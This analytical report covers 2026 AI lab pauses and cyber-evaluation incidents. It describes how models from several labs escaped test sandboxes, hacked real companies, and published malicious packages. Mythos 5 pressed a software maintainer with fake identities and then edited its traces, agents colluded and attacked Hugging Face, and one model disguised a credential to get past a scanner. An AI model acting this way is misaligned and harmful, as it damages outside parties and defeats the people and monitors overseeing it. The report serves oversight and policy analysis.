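If all of these are true, a careful lab's pause can increase total risk. Anthropic acknowledged in February that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

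Rivals would probably continue in most cases if one lab slowed down. Employees of several labs have publicly described the competitive pressure against slowing down alone, and a company that sees a competitor stop has a chance to catch up. Still, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused in 2026, which shows that labs sometimes stop despite competition. Each had its own reasons, so this is weak evidence that one lab's pause would encourage another's. Williams and Freund think a pause could have had that effect by spurring action on the wider problem.

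A lab that pauses alone loses its lead only if the pause lasts longer than the lead. Whether the new leader would be more reckless depends on who is second, and every lab can believe that it is the careful one. If they all do, each has a reason to keep going. Amodei acknowledges that similar but less severe incidents than OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face have happened at Anthropic. Anthropic may still be more careful than its rivals, but outsiders shouldn't rely on its own assessment of that.

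The claim about safety research is weaker for a short pause. In his September essay, Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine" of insight into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. A lab that stopped training would still have those models to study. After a year or two it might miss problems that appear only in newer models, and it might also lack the revenue to pay for the research, but a pause of a few weeks would be too short for either to happen.

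Influence is harder to assess. Anthropic stayed at the frontier from 2023 to 2026, and several governments wrote laws that resemble its framework. Yet by its own account it failed to get much action on safety from the federal government. Perhaps it would have achieved less from further behind, or perhaps a costly pause would have been more persuasive than another report. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* suggests that a pause might not persuade others, since a lab that stopped only because its own rules required it might look as if it had sabotaged itself and now wanted to hold everyone else back.

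Together, the premises make a good case against a pause with no end date while careless rivals are close behind, but a poor one against a pause of a few weeks by a lab with a comfortable lead.

### Six weeks out of a three-month lead

Suppose one lab is 13 weeks ahead of its nearest rival, and both normally advance at the same speed. The leader stops all work on capabilities for six weeks.

| What the rival does | Leader's remaining lead | Time gained for safety |
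|---|---|---|
| Keeps going | 7 weeks | Six weeks for the leader only |
| Also stops for six weeks | 13 weeks | Six weeks for both |
| Promises to stop but secretly continues; the leader finds out after two weeks and restarts | 11 weeks | Two weeks for the leader only |

If the rival keeps going, the leader can take two such pauses and still be one week ahead. A third would put it five weeks behind. If the rival matches each pause, the leader can keep pausing without losing any of its lead.

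A rival's promise to match the pause is only as useful to the leader as the leader's confidence that the rival will keep it. If the leader thinks there is an even chance that the rival will stop, its expected lead is 10 weeks. At 90% confidence, its expected lead is 12.4 weeks. The rival has the same worry, because if it stops while the leader secretly continues, it will fall from 13 weeks behind to 19.

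Inspections reduce both the harm that cheating does to the honest lab and the cheat's reward. If inspectors detect cheating after two weeks, the leader loses at most two weeks of its lead instead of six, and the rival gains no more than that while risking exposure. A lab that would refuse to stop on a promise alone might therefore agree if inspectors could see both sides' training schedules and chips. Secret research into better methods would be harder to detect, because it needs far fewer chips than training a frontier model.

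The example simplifies in two ways. A real pause rarely stops all work, so delaying only pretraining by six weeks would shorten the lead by less than six weeks. But labs also make more progress per week than they used to. If a lab improves its models twice as fast as a year earlier, which was METR's October finding for Anthropic on well-specified tasks, it would lose about as much progress in a six-week pause now as in a twelve-week pause then.

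### The employees' letter

In late July 2026, shortly after the attack on Hugging Face became public, more than a thousand employees of frontier labs signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". thezvi reproduced the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and counted 1,224 signatures. The employees warned that automated AI research might advance capabilities faster than people could understand or control them, and that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

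The letter's signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, so people who disagreed about whether a slowdown was necessary could all sign it.

Amodei and several of Anthropic's co-founders signed. Other signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen; Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind; and Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist. thezvi noted that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was conspicuously missing.

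An early count by Andrew Trask, which thezvi quotes, found that the letter had 546 signatures from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google and its DeepMind lab. These were about 9.8%, 3.3% and 1.9% of their staff, based on LinkedIn employee numbers. The percentages are rough, and many people who didn't sign may have agreed with the letter or never been asked. But the letter carried more weight than one would expect from the percentages, because the signatories included some of the people who decide what the labs train.

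OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, but neither endorsement obliged the company to slow down. OpenAI said that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to slow it, and offered to help the US government and other labs develop ways of doing so. Anthropic said its research on recursive self-improvement, published in June, pointed to the same need.

The signatories had different ideas of what the tools were for, even within OpenAI. Dean Ball thought the United States and China would be enough to start with. Jason Wolfe wanted to begin with more openness at home about training, internal deployment and the pace of progress. Micah Carroll thought the world might urgently need an internationally coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban. Another OpenAI signatory opposed stopping altogether.

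Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, thought the letter greatly understated the danger. He compared the signatories to engineers who disagree over whether a bridge has a small or a very large chance of collapsing, but open their joint statement by praising the better commutes it could bring. People would close such a bridge at once, he argued. He also saw little use in "security measures" or "oversight" once machines much smarter than people were improving themselves. thezvi broadly agreed with this criticism but thought a blunter letter would have lost important signatures. Critics on the opposite side objected that even preparing for international coordination was a step towards tyranny.

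Soares's objection depends mostly on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is. If a catastrophe is likely and near, a request to develop tools is far too little. But a government that wanted to stop AI development completely would still need ways to check that other countries had stopped, so the work the employees asked for would also be useful under his plan.

### Amodei's case for pacing

In June 2026, Amodei argued that governments should block dangerous AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His September essay went further and called for a slower pace across the frontier. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors, and he feared that this progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control the models.

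Amodei's other reason was the attack on Hugging Face. The damage was minimal, but OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to hack the system that graded them. He worried that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned group of more capable agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He didn't publish a calculation to support this forecast.

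Amodei proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, Anthropic immediately committed to giving embedded evaluators ongoing access, and he wanted governments to require the same of other labs. Second, he wanted frontier companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, he wanted democratic governments to seek agreement with authoritarian ones as far as possible, while taking seriously how hard it would be to verify compliance.

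Amodei believed that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if labs used the time for alignment research. A year is nearly nine six-week pauses. A lab with a three-month lead would fall behind by the end of its third pause, so no single lab could gain a year and stay in front. This is the main reason his plan depends on other companies.

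Coordinated pacing may also need China to take part. Amodei wrote that it would not sacrifice the United States' lead, but he later estimated that the lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. If American labs took a year longer to reach a given level and Chinese labs kept their speed, most or all of that lead would disappear. His assurance therefore holds only if China also slows down, if something else holds Chinese labs back, or if the American slowdown is much shorter than the year or two he hoped for.

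### Why labs can't simply agree to slow down

Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the July letter, also named antitrust as an obstacle. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to hold back their next models for six months would be the kind of deal competition law largely exists to prevent, because customers would wait longer for better products and the companies would face less pressure to cut prices.

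A sincere concern for safety may not be enough of a defence under antitrust law. The National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the society and held that anyone who thinks competition itself is harmful should take the argument to Congress. Labs would find it easier to defend shared testing standards, which don't directly limit what anyone may build or sell.

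A lab can also make its own conduct depend on what others do, as Anthropic did when it promised to match the precautions of careful competitors. This requires no agreement, although regulators could still treat public signals between rivals as an invitation to collude. A firm joint limit would be legally safer if Congress exempted the labs from antitrust law or the government imposed the same limit on all of them. Both options require federal action, and Anthropic wrote in February that discussions of safety in the federal government had "yet to gain meaningful traction".

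## Security tests that reached outside systems, and the tests then suspended

Evaluators often measure how well a model can hack by setting it a capture-the-flag exercise. They hide secret information, the flag, in a simulated company network and tell the model to break in and retrieve it. The model runs without its usual filters. If someone leaves the simulated network connected to the internet, little except the model's own judgement stops it from attacking a real company. In 2026, models from at least four labs attacked real companies during such tests.

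All four labs had used test environments built by Irregular, an Israeli firm that assesses the cybersecurity risks of AI models. The firm was an established choice for this work. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI had cited Irregular's evaluations in system cards for models from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and that Irregular had co-written papers with both Anthropic and RAND on protecting models.

### Four incidents at Anthropic

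Anthropic began checking its past tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a review of 141,006 test runs turned up six in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. The review missed some transcripts, and in August staff found a seventh run, from January. In a later alignment assessment, Anthropic said it had then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The seven runs involved four models:

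- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 could neither complete its task nor abort it. It found a stored password, gained administrator access to an outside system, changed settings and accessed an individual's personal data.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, in four separate runs. It took login credentials, downloaded user data and deleted records. In every run its written reasoning acknowledged that the company was real, but it didn't stop for that reason.
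- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.
- An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

Each run lasted between 10 and 34 hours. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic could reach at first had noticed anything. The office of US Representative Casar complained in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for about three months, and that the company had given no indication in its answers that its own systems would ever have caught it. The January incident went undetected for about seven months.

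In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Its prompt had told Claude that there was no internet access, and Claude's reasoning often described the real systems as part of a simulation. Anthropic later reran Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript, making it clearer that the targets were real. This barely changed what the model did, and it stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model may have stopped by luck, since it continued the attack in most reruns. Anthropic now judges the behaviour more harshly, as a mixture of biased reasoning and recklessness. Test designers therefore can't count on a model to notice that a target is real and leave it alone.

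### OpenAI, Meta and Google

Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that one of OpenAI's models had exploited a real website with the same name as a fictional target. In early August, Meta similarly disclosed that one of its models had exploited a vulnerability in another company's service, in a statement quoted in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reported, citing an unnamed source, that it had also changed the other company's internal systems. Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* reported that Meta had learned of the incident from Irregular and promised a full report once it had the facts.

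Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May. It guessed a password in one case and found credentials in public online repositories in the other two (The Business Times, *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*). Irregular told Google about the break-ins in late July, but Google said nothing publicly until *The Wall Street Journal* asked about them in September. According to Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026), Google said the event didn't warrant disclosure because the model had done no damage and had disconnected when it discovered the mistake.

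Google compared the episode to a bug bounty, a scheme in which a company rewards outsiders for reporting security flaws. The comparison is weak because a company that offers a bounty invites people to look for flaws, whereas Gemini broke in by accident and without permission. Google also said that its model had "acted appropriately". Stopping was better than continuing, but the model stopped only after it had broken in. Anthropic's reruns also show that one good decision is weak evidence of what a model would do next time.

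### Who left the connection open

The labs and Irregular agree that the internet should not have been reachable, but they describe the error differently. Anthropic's description also changed between its July post and its share prospectus, which it filed publicly on 26 October. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* summarises what the prospectus said about the tests. Irregular gave its version in *Addressing Recent Incidents*.

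| Account | Why the internet was reachable | What the set-up or instructions required |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July | A "misunderstanding" with Irregular, and a misconfiguration neither had noticed | Anthropic's prompt told the model it had no internet access |
| Anthropic's prospectus, as reported by NDTV | An error during tests with an outside partner | Web access disabled |
| OpenAI | A misconfiguration in the testing environment | Isolation from the internet |
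| Meta, as reported by The Star | A misconfiguration by Irregular | No internet access, by implication |
| Google, as reported by Rediff | A connection left open by mistake in an exercise on Irregular's infrastructure | Isolation from the internet |
| Irregular | Access "unintentionally made available" | An attack on addresses inside the simulation |

The word "misunderstanding" suggests that Anthropic and Irregular had different ideas of the set-up, while NDTV's phrase "despite instructions" suggests that Anthropic asked for the right thing and didn't get it. Anthropic is about to sell shares, so it has an obvious reason to prefer the second version. Both could be true if Irregular misread an instruction, but none of these accounts quotes the instruction or the contract, so outsiders can't tell what Irregular had agreed to do. The press reports also describe the incidents as previously undisclosed,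 although Anthropic had published three of the four in July.

In its post, Irregular accepts that its staff failed to notice that a fictional company's name matched a real web address. But it traces all the labs' disclosures to a single test scenario, while Anthropic describes a different scenario for each of its first three incidents. The matching name also doesn't explain the malicious package or the scan of 9,000 targets. One outside critic told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader", because it gave no dates or criteria for checking the improvements. Irregular wrote that it had waited for all the relevant customers to comment publicly before publishing, but Calcalist's report on the post lists only Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI as having done so.

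Irregular says its tests usually involve thousands of simulations, with results due in about 48 to 72 hours. It says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Nobody could read that many transcripts in three days, and ordinary security software is little help because almost everything a model does in a hacking test looks like an attack. Short test windows are therefore a security problem as well as a scientific one, because evaluators have less time to check the environment beforehand and to read what the model did in it.

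### The British tests with the internet left on

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately switched on internet access, partly so that agents could download tools, and had deliberately switched off the developers' filters. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks. In ten runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

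In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities and used them to press a human maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it admits that only human vigilance prevented harm in several cases. One agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents used its accounts.

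GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions came from a single run, so Mythos 5 accounts for the other nine. Mythos 5 had 43 runs, so it went beyond its authorised limits in about one run in five. This rate isn't comparable with Irregular's rate of less than one in 10,000, because every AISI agent had internet access, the exercise was very hard, and a faulty prompt in some runs made it look impossible to solve by the intended route. OpenAI adds that the prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but didn't explain how they could use the internet.

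AISI's security team noticed the problem because data was leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped the runs within about an hour of the alert, but the agents had been active for up to three days. AISI had no monitoring on the exercise itself. It had considered this risk acceptable with earlier models and concedes it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It will now require a specific justification for internet access, restrict which sites agents can reach, and monitor tests as they run.

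The open connection let AISI measure hacking ability more realistically. It also showed, by accident, that a model would deceive real people without being told to, which a sealed test could hardly have established. But it exposed software maintainers to risk without their consent. AISI said it opened the connection so that agents could fetch tools, so a list of permitted download sites would probably have kept most of the realism.

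### What Anthropic suspended

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it first saw signs of the problem. It restarted the internal ones fairly soon and had resumed the external ones by 31 August, when it published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), so the external tests were suspended for at most 39 days. The company is the only source for the length and scope of these suspensions.

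During the halt, Anthropic built a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Anthropic also moved its riskiest internal tests to more strongly isolated environments. It checked its sandboxes and found several misconfigurations that models had exploited, though none had led to a break-in elsewhere.

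The company also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning (RL) environments for several weeks. These are the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks during an RL run. The company has since restarted most RL, but on 31 August some high-risk environments were still paused until a human could review them, and others until a classifier was improved.

Before resuming external tests, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to new practices:

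- Run tests in a sealed environment without internet access by default, and verify the configuration before every evaluation.
- Have the model look for ways out of the environment first, under close human supervision and with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds.
- Check that the exercise has a solution, because agents that can't complete a task often look for other routes.
- State which targets and actions are allowed, and phrase limits as orders ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access").
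- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic continuously, and end any run that goes beyond its limits.

The rule about phrasing addresses a flaw in the earlier tests. They falsely told Claude that there was no internet access, which gave it a reason to treat whatever it found as simulated. An order not to use the internet would still have applied when that claim turned out to be wrong. Continuous monitoring needs more care. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on the old transcripts, those that block actions live caught the behaviour reliably, but one that reviews a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated.

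In early April, Anthropic began moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, because its models had become more attractive to thieves and its own use of AI agents was growing quickly. Some researchers temporarily left pretraining or RL to help, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work by early summer, before anyone knew of the break-ins. Some news reports, including ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, wrongly treated this transfer as a response to the incidents. Anthropic's later transfer of more than 100 staff was a separate move.

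Anthropic doesn't say how much working time this took. If the 150 engineers spent an average of two months on it, that would be 25 person-years, not counting the researchers. The company also froze changes to its RL environments for about a month from April while staff repaired the system. They flagged more than 10% of the environments as faulty and reinstated them only after fixing them. Anthropic concedes that the spring effort overlooked evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all".

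### What a halt in testing costs

Stopping the tests protected outsiders but cut off evidence about models that Anthropic was still developing. The company mentions pausing only its higher-risk RL environments, so other training presumably continued. Outside testers often get just a week or two before a release, so a halt of up to 39 days could have removed an entire round of tests. Anthropic does not say in its August post which tests it cancelled or postponed, or whether it made any decision about a model without them.

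How much a lab loses by suspending tests depends mainly on whether it also pauses its other work. If training, internal deployment and release all stop with the tests, the lab only gets the evidence later. If they continue, the lab has to make decisions about a new model using results from an older one. A lab that announces a halt in testing should therefore say what it will not train, use or release until the tests resume.

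A halt is more disruptive when labs share a contractor, because one firm's mistake can interrupt testing at several competitors at once, just when they all want to know whether their models behave in the same way. OpenAI reported that Irregular, one such contractor, paused the affected evaluations after finding a problem that involved several labs.

Sealed simulations can partly replace the suspended tests. In Anthropic's replica of a faulty capture-the-flag exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. This comparison is useful and put no outsiders at risk. But in the replica of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated. They might behave better on the real internet, or they might convince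 themselves that it is simulated too. Anthropic's audits before release had also not found misalignment as severe as the incidents later revealed.

### Who should be responsible for isolation

In the tests that went wrong at Anthropic, Irregular built the network, while Anthropic supplied the model and wrote the prompt. Either company could have prevented the break-ins, and each apparently relied partly on the other. Anthropic wrote that checking the internet connections beforehand and monitoring the logs live would have helped, and that both companies could have reviewed the records more thoroughly. It is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which is sensible but does not admit legal liability.

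The contractor is best placed to check a network it built, and should have to confirm before each evaluation that the network is sealed. Final responsibility should still rest with the lab, because it decides to hand over a model without its usual safeguards and can withhold access until someone has tested the isolation. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned how the company governs the decision to reduce safeguards during tests. OpenAI said in August that it would review how it agrees on scope, internet access, monitoring and stop conditions with outside testers.

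This arrangement works less well when the evaluator is supposed to be independent. A lab that is responsible for an evaluator's mistakes will want to supervise the tests and forbid the riskier ones. Under Anthropic's new practices, testers who need internet access for a pre-release model must work with the company to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes too far. This is a reasonable precaution after what happened at AISI, but it gives the company some influence over how realistic a government test of its own model can be. A lab could misuse such a rule to delay an unwelcome test, though there is no sign that Anthropic has done so. An evaluator that runs its own environment, as AISI does, could instead take responsibility for isolating it and have another organisation inspect the isolation. The lab would then need to see the inspection result but not the test.

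### Leaks through testers and vendors

An outside tester could also leak the lab's own model weights or algorithmic secrets, but there seems to be no documented case of this. Irregular says it has no evidence that anyone breached its customers' systems or leaked their data. Anthropic says its tests ran on infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems.

Contractors who are not evaluators can also get access with fewer safeguards than a lab intends. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on those chats from May 2025 until April 2026. That gap weakened protection against misuse, which is a different problem from a leak of weights or methods.

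No evaluator is known to have leaked anything from a lab, but that is only mildly reassuring. Copying a file usually leaves a record, whereas describing a method in conversation does not. Until recently, few evaluators had also been close enough to a lab's research to learn much worth leaking.

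## OpenAI's training pauses of July to September 2026

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during tests on OpenAI's own systems. In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it didn't intend to release. Agents running on these models found ways to leave each other messages and reach the internet, although OpenAI had enabled neither in many of the environments. In July, OpenAI gave one of the models a set of very hard hacking tasks, without the safeguards it applies to its products. Agents that got stuck began working together and looked for answers on other companies' systems. Starting on 11 July, they broke into Hugging Face, ran code on dozens of servers and took some private data. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and two days later OpenAI announced that its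 models were responsible, according to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour separately.

Over the next ten weeks, OpenAI stopped several kinds of work and disclosed an earlier stoppage from before the attack. OpenAI is the only source for most of the details below.

| When | What stopped | What continued | Stated reason | How long | Condition for restarting |
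|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date undisclosed; made public 20 July | Staff use of a model built for very long tasks | Not stated | The model got round its sandbox and other restrictions | Not disclosed | New tests, more alignment training, monitoring of whole sessions |
| Immediately after the attack came to light | Use of frontier models in research clusters, where they could run code or use tools with internet access | A limited, more secure way of running code, restored "fairly quickly" | The Hugging Face attack | Varied | A separate check of each workload |
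| After the attack; made public 18 August | RL on the latest models intended for release | Other research and product work | Time to secure research environments and extend monitoring | Two weeks | No specific test given |
| 7 August | Work on Astra that didn't meet new security requirements | Work on Astra that did | Astra might have critical hacking abilities | No end date given | A move to more secure environments, safety and alignment work first |
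| Made public 18 August | The largest planned RL run | Smaller training runs and tests | More evidence needed on alignment and safeguards | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements in place |
| 20 September | Training and evaluation of the most capable models, and their internal use with tools | Tests of the company's defences by AI agents | A model in training reached the internet | 11 days, until 1 October | Security tests, repairs, better monitoring and shutdown systems |
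| September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Other releases | More time needed to meet safety standards | Still held back on 18 November | No details given |

### What "pause" meant each time

The first pause affected only staff use of one model, which OpenAI had designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a test in which staff told the model to post its results only on Slack, the company's chat service. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and posted the results to a public code repository. On another task, it disguised a login credential to get past a security scanner.

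OpenAI withdrew the model, added new monitoring and replayed some of the earlier situations. The monitoring caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be minor. Some people would disagree about one of these, in which the model tried and failed to enter parts of the system that belonged to other employees, without good reason. OpenAI concluded that testing must go together with close monitoring. It published these findings on 20 July, the same day it linked its own agents to the Hugging Face attack. Its chain-of-thought monitors had not been running during the tests that led to the attack.

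The two-week pause in August was broader but still covered only part of training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a pause in RL on the company's latest models "intended for deployment". It doesn't mention pretraining, which may have continued. The model behind most of the attack also fell outside that description, because OpenAI had never planned to release it. The company separately quarantined that model's weights.

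OpenAI slowed work on Astra, later released as GPT-6 Astra, because early evidence suggested it might have reached the Critical level for hacking, which is above High in the company's safety policy. Astra had no part in the attack. A model at the Critical level can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The halt applied to individual workloads, so some Astra training and testing continued while a "significant number" of other workloads waited for more secure environments. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September.

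OpenAI also held back larger RL runs for future versions of Astra. On 18 August it described the largest as "planned" and on hold, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company "restarted" the run on 28 August. It is unclear whether the company interrupted the run or delayed its start. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra applied to the model's release. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had planned to release the model in October, but that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI hasn't said what its own staff may still do with it.

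### Why headlines and company wording differ

In August, headlines made the stops sound broader than they were. Fortune (2026) announced a two-week pause in "AI training", though its article explained that other research and product work continued. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) referred to a "pause in its development". Three days later, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) said that only "some portions" of the work had stopped. OpenAI's own wording also changed, and by 1 September it was describing the two-week pause as covering "certain frontier training", including some of Astra's.

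Press Trust of India quoted OpenAI as stopping "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models in September, though most headlines mentioned only training. Inference means running an existing model. A lab that stops inference with tool use can't test the model on tasks that require tools or let staff use it as an agent, so the September pause affected much more of the company's daily work than the August one.

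Reports also differed on when and why the September pause began. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* put the trigger on 2 September, but the pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, so it must have started on 20 September. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, published on a Chinese technology site, linked the pause to growing reports of agents gaining access to sensitive areas, while OpenAI attributed the pause to one model in training. The company was disclosing several incidents around the same time, which probably explains the confusion.

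OpenAI added to the confusion by using the same word for stops of very different sizes and by reporting some of them late. It seems to have announced the two-week pause only after it ended.

### How the September pause ended

OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For those three weeks, the company had not confirmed to outsiders that it was training its most advanced models again. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it had restarted both RL training and internal inference.

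The model that caused the pause had used a configuration error to get limited internet access. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, the model reached another company's chatbot from an environment that was supposed to have no internet connection. After the July attack, OpenAI had reduced such connections but kept some for measurement, logging and authentication. OpenAI now set teams of AI agents to attack its defences, and they found weaknesses that gave them limited internet access through almost all of those services. The security requirements OpenAI had considered good enough to restart its large run on 28 August had apparently left many gaps.

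OpenAI fixed the flaws and decided to train its frontier models without live internet access. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the company built an offline collection of web pages for training. OpenAI didn't specify what improvements would justify reconnecting the models.

OpenAI wrote that its tests of the repaired system had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" without the monitors noticing. This doesn't rule out a route that is hard to exploit, or an easy one that the monitors would notice. METR and Redwood had found other weaknesses in an earlier pilot review and hadn't verified OpenAI's fixes for them.

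### What the pauses cost

Lost training time is the easiest loss to estimate. OpenAI paused RL on its latest models intended for release for about 25 of the 73 days between 20 July and 1 October. For a lab with a 13-week lead, that is more than a quarter of the lead. The actual loss was probably smaller, because other research continued and the engineers could prepare later runs. But the largest run was on hold for more than two weeks if OpenAI stopped it soon after discovering the attack.

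OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it didn't give a total. It also didn't publish how many staff it moved to security, safety and alignment, whereas Anthropic gave a figure of about 150 engineers for its spring effort. Experts told Fortune that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. The estimate excludes staff time and whatever OpenAI lost by delaying its research. It also predates the September tests, which used a "vast amount" of computing power, according to Business Standard.

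The new monitoring could eventually slow OpenAI more than the pauses did, because it will use computing power for as long as the company keeps the system running. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the inference it covers. If that overhead applied to everything a fixed number of chips did, they would do about a sixth less useful work, equivalent to losing two months a year. The actual loss is smaller because the overhead doesn't apply to all of OpenAI's computing.

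The pauses had a smaller effect on products. AFP reported that OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after it slowed work on the model. OpenAI had never published an earlier release date, so outsiders cannot calculate the delay. It also released GPT-6.1 Sol, but GPT-6.1 Astra missed its planned October release and was still on hold in mid-November. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that the company's new requirements slow its releases. A later post by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman described the decision to pause as a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary. They had an interest in emphasising that disadvantage because they were asking rivals to accept shared rules.

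Other missing details matter more than the cost. OpenAI hasn't published the exact dates of the two-week pause, how many runs it held back, or what its chips did in the meantime. It also hasn't explained what evidence persuaded it to restart the largest run on 28 August, two days after describing that run as still on hold. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, so their investigation couldn't fill these gaps.

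### Were the pauses voluntary?

The main criticism of the pauses is that OpenAI stopped only after its safeguards had failed, although it had earlier reasons to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on others. In late May, one team saw agents using the unauthorised message board and reaching the internet. On 4 July, heavy activity by the agents knocked out an internal service. OpenAI opened a security investigation the next day, rebuilt the service and resumed its hacking tests, and by 8 July the agents were online again.

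Stopping the hacking tests on 5 July until staff understood what the agents had been doing might have prevented the attack with little loss. OpenAI also found that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Both measures look easier in hindsight than they were, and the leaders who handled the July outage hadn't known about the message board. But the company accepts that it should have responded faster to some early signals.

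OpenAI chose to pause, and it gave up training time while competitors kept working. No regulator ordered it to stop training, and a White House official told Axios that the company had voluntarily informed the administration about delaying Astra. Anthropic claimed at the time that its guardrails prevented the kinds of behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had itself paused higher-risk RL environments for several weeks.

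The Astra pause was not entirely voluntary, because OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already required safeguards during the development of any model that reached the Critical level, whether or not the company planned to release it. But OpenAI wrote that rule itself, and it acted on preliminary evidence 25 days before it formally gave Astra the rating. In its August posts, OpenAI did not cite a similar rule for the two-week RL pause.

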